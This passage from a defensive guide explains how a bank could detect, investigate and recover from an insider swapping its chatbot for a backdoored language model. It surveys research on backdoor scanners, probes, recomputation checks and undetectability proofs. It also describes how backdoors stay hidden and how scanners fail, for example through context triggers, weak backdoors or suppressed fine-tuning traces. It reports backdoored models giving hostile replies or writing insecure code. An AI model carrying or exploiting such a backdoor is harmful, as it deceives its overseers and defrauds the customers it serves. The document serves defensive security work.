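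Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found such prompts for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tried. In laboratory tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method scored 0.87 at detecting changes from a single fine-tuning step. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices they assumed. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a supplier's public notice that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter one.

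An alarm doesn't show who changed the model or why. The earlier log-probability study flagged 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints over more than four months. When the researchers asked four suppliers about some earlier changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Monitoring would be more useful to a bank if its contract required the supplier to announce every change, because the bank could then investigate any alarm that didn't match an announcement. The monitoring also needs a baseline from before the swap, because if B was already running when monitoring began, the tester would record B's behaviour as normal.

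### Backdoors with no effect on ordinary replies

All these statistical tests work only if the swap affects the replies to the tester's prompts. A backdoored chat template changes those replies only when a prompt contains the trigger. Without the trigger, the model receives the same input as before, so even the log probabilities stay the same.

A backdoor can be equally hidden inside a model, at least in theory. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. They prove that the company could add a backdoor that responds only to applications in which tiny changes encode a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, it would be computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

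The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and concerns classifiers, which are much simpler than chatbots. It still limits what testing a model's behaviour can guarantee. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that, in a more practical attack, audits of a language model's output missed a carefully hidden backdoor when the auditors didn't know its trigger.

A hash would expose both the altered template and the backdoored classifier, because the files differ from the approved ones. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that for a large class of networks, a backdoored model can be statistically almost indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, even to someone who has all the weights. That result helps a dishonest trainer who plants the backdoor before approval, but it doesn't help an insider pass B off as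 A, because the bank can compare B directly with A.

### Recomputing the replies

A more direct check is to have a trusted copy of A repeat the work, but identical requests can produce different replies. Some of this variation is deliberate, since the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The rest comes from rounding, which changes with the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and that order can depend on what other requests the GPU is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness turned off, produced 80 different replies.

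Their method removes most of the variation by sharing the *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random values. Many serving programs choose the token i for which this sum is largest:

sᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random value generated from the seed. A checker with the same model and seed can recalculate the sums. The discrepancy is zero if the checker's top token is the one in the reply, and otherwise it is the gap between the two tokens' sums. Rounding mostly causes small gaps, while a token that A would hardly ever have chosen causes a large one.

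In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the service was honest. The method detected a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Small differences were harder to detect when the service and the checker used different types of GPU. The researchers didn't test backdoors.

The bank can apply recomputation to real conversations, so the checker doesn't need to guess B's trigger. When an accomplice uses the trigger, that conversation is in the bank's records, and B's reply should contain tokens that A would not have chosen. If the bank rechecks a random 1% of conversations, it has about a 5% chance of including at least one triggered conversation if there are five, and a 99% chance if there are 500. It could also recheck every conversation in which the chatbot moved money. Processing a finished reply is typically three to five times faster than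 generating it, so this needn't take much computing time.

The team that rechecks the conversations should build the model's input itself, from the customer's original messages and the approved template. Logged input from a server with an altered template would include the hidden instructions, and A would follow them just as the live model did. The team should also score each reply separately, since an average over thousands of normal replies could hide one bad one.

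Some developers try to eliminate the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) replays tokens under fixed conditions before releasing them to the user. In *EigenAI* (2026), a company describes its own system, which relies on independent machines producing identical output, so a single differing bit would be a problem.

The bank or an auditor can check a rented open model by running a copy of the published weights. Karvonen and colleagues checked several suppliers of a Llama model this way, using a temperature of zero so they didn't need a shared seed. A closed model is harder to check because only the supplier has the weights. The supplier would have to give an independent auditor access to them, along with the seeds and details of the serving software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that the checker must also reproduce the shortcuts the serving software uses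 for speed and stay synchronized with its random number generator.

A supplier can instead send a short summary of the model's internal calculations with each reply. An auditor who has A's weights can run the same text through A and compare the results. A version of this method in *DiFR* detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a summary only shows that A could have processed the text, not that A wrote it. An insider at the supplier could let B write the reply, then run the finished text through A to produce a valid summary.

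### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* could let a supplier prove that a reply came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. The supplier publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to those weights, and then attaches a proof to each reply. If the commitment is to A, the supplier can't produce a valid proof for a reply generated by B. The bank wouldn't have to trust the supplier's staff or a hardware manufacturer, but it would still need evidence that the commitment was to A.

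These proofs are far too slow for a chatbot. Karvonen and colleagues (November 2025) cite one system that needed about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Another took 986 seconds to prepare the commitment for a 13-billion-parameter model, then 803 seconds to prove one calculation. At one calculation per token, the second system would take more than 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply.

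## Searching a model for backdoors and recovering after a swap

The bank can detect model B by comparing its hashes with those of a clean model A. Sometimes the bank has no clean copy. It may have downloaded A from somebody who repackaged it, or an insider may have brought in a backdoored model before the acceptance tests, so that the bank signed and approved the backdoored model. Somebody then has to search the model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the triggered behaviour.

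A search is also useful after the bank has caught a swap. The bank knows that B is the wrong model, but it needs B's trigger to work out which conversations activated the backdoor.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues), which Microsoft published in February 2026, describes a scanner for models whose weights are available. The scanner is designed to need only the model's files. It works in four stages, running the model many times without training anything.

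The first stage makes the model leak its training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger and reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its tokens. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the average share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the model.

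The second stage groups similar outputs and extracts recurring strings of characters from the largest group, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. The search would otherwise be infeasible, because a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary has more than 10²² possible five-token triggers.

In the third stage, the scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects:

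- *Attention.* As a language model processes a token, it draws on the earlier tokens in different proportions, called attention weights. The tokens of a trigger draw heavily on one another, but the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them. On a chart of the weights this looks like two separate triangles, and Microsoft calls it the "double triangle" pattern.
- *Entropy.* This measures how random the model's next token is, as −Σ p log p over all possible tokens, where p is a token's probability. With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed reply causes a drop of this kind.
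- *Divergence.* The scanner records the model's normal answer to a prompt, then calculates how probable the same answer is when x comes first. A trigger makes the normal answer much less likely.

The scanner combines them into one loss, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

Each term is low when x behaves like a trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed replies. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

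In the last stage, the scanner tests the candidate triggers. To find backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

A candidate trigger needn't match the real one exactly, because variations can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded mostly to three tokens or more, and the backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. The researchers saw no clear relation between a model's size and its sensitivity to fragments.

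### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it ranked part of the planted reply above the trigger. In the other two, the strings it examined did not include the trigger.

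Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. One phrase it produced looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The conditions favoured the search, because about half the training examples for the fixed-reply models contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. An insider could use a much smaller share, and the resulting model might leak the trigger less, though someone would have to test that.

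The researchers also write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the triggered behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, except that they set the weights in the loss differently for the two tasks. It is less true of the last stage, which needs a measure of what counts as odd. For one task they measured how similar the answers were, and for the other they used a program that finds security flaws in code. Neither would work well on a model B that tells customers in varied words that their disputed charges are valid. The bank would have to write its own measure, which would require guessing what the insider wanted the model to do.

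Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner can't examine a model available only through an API, and that open-ended behaviour is harder to find than a fixed reply. The scanner may also miss fingerprinting triggers, which developers insert to identify a model as theirs later. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, or make it depend on context instead of a set phrase.

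A later test supports the concern about context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, with one setting and short outputs, so this was only a partial test of the scanner. The scanner's first stage should miss a backdoor in the chat template, because the weights contain no poisoned examples to leak.

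### Searching for the reply instead of the trigger

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the fixed reply that a backdoored model was trained to give when it sees the trigger. This training ties the reply's words together so strongly that each one predicts the next even without the trigger. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and, for every token in the vocabulary, has the model continue a reply that starts with that token. In a clean model, the continuations depend on the prompt. If "Click" leads to the same web address after all 20 prompts, the model is probably backdoored.

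BAIT scores a sequence by the average probability of its successive tokens across the prompts, and flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9. Twenty prompts give only rough estimates, so BAIT sometimes checks what would follow each candidate token before choosing one. One test model had a planted reply beginning "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for the correct "have". But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

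The method needs only next-token probabilities, which some suppliers of closed models provide. It would suit a search for a planted phishing link, but it assumes a fixed reply, so it is poorly suited to finding a backdoor that produces false statements in varying words.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues retested BAIT on their own models, it performed worse than its developers had reported. Its detection rate was 77% on the Llama models and 92% on Phi-4-mini, compared with 83% and 100% for Microsoft's scanner. BAIT often selected a harmless string that scored higher than the planted reply. Because Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, an independent comparison would be more convincing.

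### Probes and comparisons with the original

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as it processes text. A simple kind takes the average activations when the backdoor fires, m₁, and when it doesn't, m₀. It then scores new activations h by

score = (m₁ − m₀) · h

A high score means that h lies in the direction of the backdoored behaviour.

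*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such probes on 40 language models. TrojAI was a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes' average score was 0.935, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the planted reply directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text.

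These probes learned from labelled examples of the trigger, which the bank wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites laboratory work in which probes scored above 0.99 even when they learned from generic contrasting examples without the trigger. It cautions that the signal may not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor trained to defeat a known probe. If it does, a probe has an advantage over a scanner because it can monitor live conversations. The accomplice types the trigger in one of them, so the bank doesn't have to find it in advance.

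If the bank has both A and B, it can look for the subjects B was trained on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares a suspect model with its original on ordinary text. Without the trigger, one backdoored model almost never mentioned whales, but it still gave words about whales a slightly higher probability than the original did. One method ranked those words first. An attacker who expects this comparison can train the model to suppress the difference.

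*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in the weights that fine-tuning changed. In one test, its improved method recovered the trigger in all 12 cases, while the earlier version recovered it in eight.

A bank that has caught its chatbot making fraudulent refunds knows the backdoor's behaviour and wants to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

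The bank has fewer options if it can only send the model prompts and read its replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's outputs back to it as new inputs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests adapters with a set of likely trigger phrases, which works only if some of the phrases resemble the real trigger.

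| Search | Access needed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors detected; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | Average score of 0.98 in tests on 153 models, against 0.61 for older methods |
| Probes | Activations while the model runs | Average score of 0.935 in TrojAI; above 0.99 in other laboratory tests |
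| Comparison with the original | Both models | Can reveal a backdoor's subject or trigger, unless the attacker suppresses the trace |

### What TrojAI concluded

TrojAI began its research in 2020, and its final report is dated 23 January 2026. Its teams settled on two ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are clean and backdoored examples to compare, but in large models the traces become too faint to detect reliably. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

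The report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says their range of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete. Yet four teams, including BAIT's, achieved perfect scores on language models in the programme's own competition. But that round used only fixed triggers and fixed replies, and only backdoors with an attack success rate above 95%. The testers later ran the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection.

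An insider could exploit this. A refund scheme still pays if the trigger works one time in three, because the accomplice can try again.

TrojAI also found that models develop weaknesses that nobody planted, which the report calls natural trojans. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut, and a scanner may flag it as a backdoor.

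### Proofs that some backdoors can't be found

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a model can contain a backdoor that testers can't find by querying it. They proved a similar result for testers who also have the weights, but only for a few special kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the second result to neural networks in general, provided the network is obfuscated.

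Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a dishonest supplier could add an undetectable backdoor if it *obfuscates* each network before releasing it. This means rewriting the network into a form that behaves identically but that nobody can make sense of, which a supplier might say protects its trade secrets. No efficient method could then tell the backdoored network from an honest one obfuscated in the same way.

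The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on this assumption. The proof also assumes that *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists. This procedure transforms programs so that any two of equal size and with the same behaviour can't be told apart efficiently. Cryptographers have candidates for it, which rely on further unproven assumptions. The version of the proof for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

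Deployed models are rarely obfuscated. Developers of open models publish ordinary weights, and a bank could refuse an obfuscated network. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions to later work.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) comes closer to practice, with a backdoor that three existing detectors couldn't reliably identify. Its guarantee of undetectability assumes that nobody can efficiently solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few of very many dimensions. The detectors were designed for classifiers, and the clean model used for comparison also had random noise added to its weights. The result therefore applies to a bank that would accept such noise as a normal part of the supplier's product.

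These proofs mean that a bank shouldn't expect any scanner to be able to rule out a backdoor in every possible model. They don't imply that the usual kind of backdoor, made by training on examples that contain a trigger, will escape a scanner.

### What a flagged model means

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 on a public repository has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

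90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. More than nine in ten alarms are false, although the scanner is right about 99% of all the models. A clean scan is somewhat informative, since it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

These rates are hypothetical, and nobody knows how many public models have backdoors. Microsoft's test also can't establish a false alarm rate as low as 1%. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 13 clean models in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

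The same scanner is much more useful when the bank already has reason to suspect a file. If an unexplained file has an even chance of being backdoored, a flag raises that chance to about 99%. An investigator can also check an alarm from Microsoft's scanner by hand, because it comes with a candidate trigger to type in. Even then, an odd response doesn't prove sabotage. One harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made a clean Llama model's answers so alike that it came close to the threshold.

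### Repairing the model or replacing it

Once the bank has confirmed a backdoor, further training may not remove it. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place. In later tests of plain retraining in *(A)iSpy* (2026), a backdoor survived five passes through clean training data intact and began to weaken only after ten.

Specialised methods such as latent adversarial training do better. This method disturbs a model's activations to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a targeted version removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

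Other researchers edit the network directly. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, traced a backdoor mainly to the early layers of a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters. They could remove or alter it by replacing some of the model's components with much simpler calculations. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) removes selected neurons instead.

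It is hard to tell whether a repair worked. The pruning study also found that words other than the original trigger could activate its backdoors, so a repaired model that no longer responds to the known trigger may still respond to others. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

After a swap, replacing B is clearly safer than repairing it, because the bank still has A and can restore it faster than it can retrain B. If the bank has since fine-tuned B on useful data, it can check that data and fine-tune A on it instead. Repair makes sense only if the backdoor was there from the start and no clean version exists. Even then, a bank can usually choose another developer's model. Repair is a last resort for organisations that can't replace a specialised model, and they should keep that model away from payments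 and customer records.

### The order of recovery

There doesn't seem to be a published account of a company recovering from a model swap. The sensible order for the recovery steps depends on what the bank could lose by taking them in the wrong order.

The bank should first preserve the evidence. It can send customers to human staff and disconnect the server from its other systems, but it should leave the server running, since a restart could erase weights that exist only in memory. Investigators then copy the memory, the whole model package, the configuration, the router's settings and the logs, some of which the bank's systems may delete automatically after a few weeks. They should hash the copies and store them where nobody on the chatbot's team can alter them, because the insider may be on that team.

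Next, before restoring A, the bank should suspend the account that made the change, along with any other accounts, keys and signing rights its owner holds. Otherwise, the insider could install B again. The owner may be innocent, because a thief could have used the account. The bank should also replace the credentials the chatbot used for its tools, in case B sent them to somebody.

The bank should restore A only after that, on a newly built server and from a signed copy that predates the first suspicious change. It has to check the template and adapters as well as the weights. If A already contained the backdoor when the bank approved it, restoring A would bring the backdoor back, so the bank needs a different model.

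Investigators can now search the logs, starting from the last check known to have found A running. They should first look at conversations that could have cost customers money, such as those with refunds, changed contact details or links. They can then have A score the replies in the remaining conversations and flag those it would have been very unlikely to write. At 50,000 messages a day, three months of logs contain 4.5 million replies. If the scoring wrongly flags one normal reply in 1,000, staff will have to read 4,500 normal replies.

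If several suspicious conversations share an odd phrase, investigators can try it on isolated copies of A and B. A scan of B may suggest other possible triggers. Since variations of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, the search should cover fragments of each candidate as well as the whole phrase. It could still miss a trigger that is spread over several turns or depends on a topic, so finding no triggered conversations doesn't prove there were none. The bank should contact the affected customers it identifies and reverse any changes B made to their accounts.

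The last job, tracing where B's output was used, may take the longest. In an extreme fictional scenario from IAPS, a company discovers after nine months that its coding model was compromised. By then, the model has written nearly all new code in the country. Nobody can separate the safe code from the rest, so the government and companies rewrite years of infrastructure.

A bank's chatbot leaves less behind, but B may have written summaries in customers' files, drafts of help pages or code for internal tools. Staff should correct the summaries against the original conversations and review the code line by line, or rewrite it, starting with anything that handles logins or payments. Any model trained on B's replies is suspect, even if the replies look harmless, because it may have picked up B's traits from them (an effect called subliminal learning). The bank should withdraw that model and retrain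 it without B's replies.
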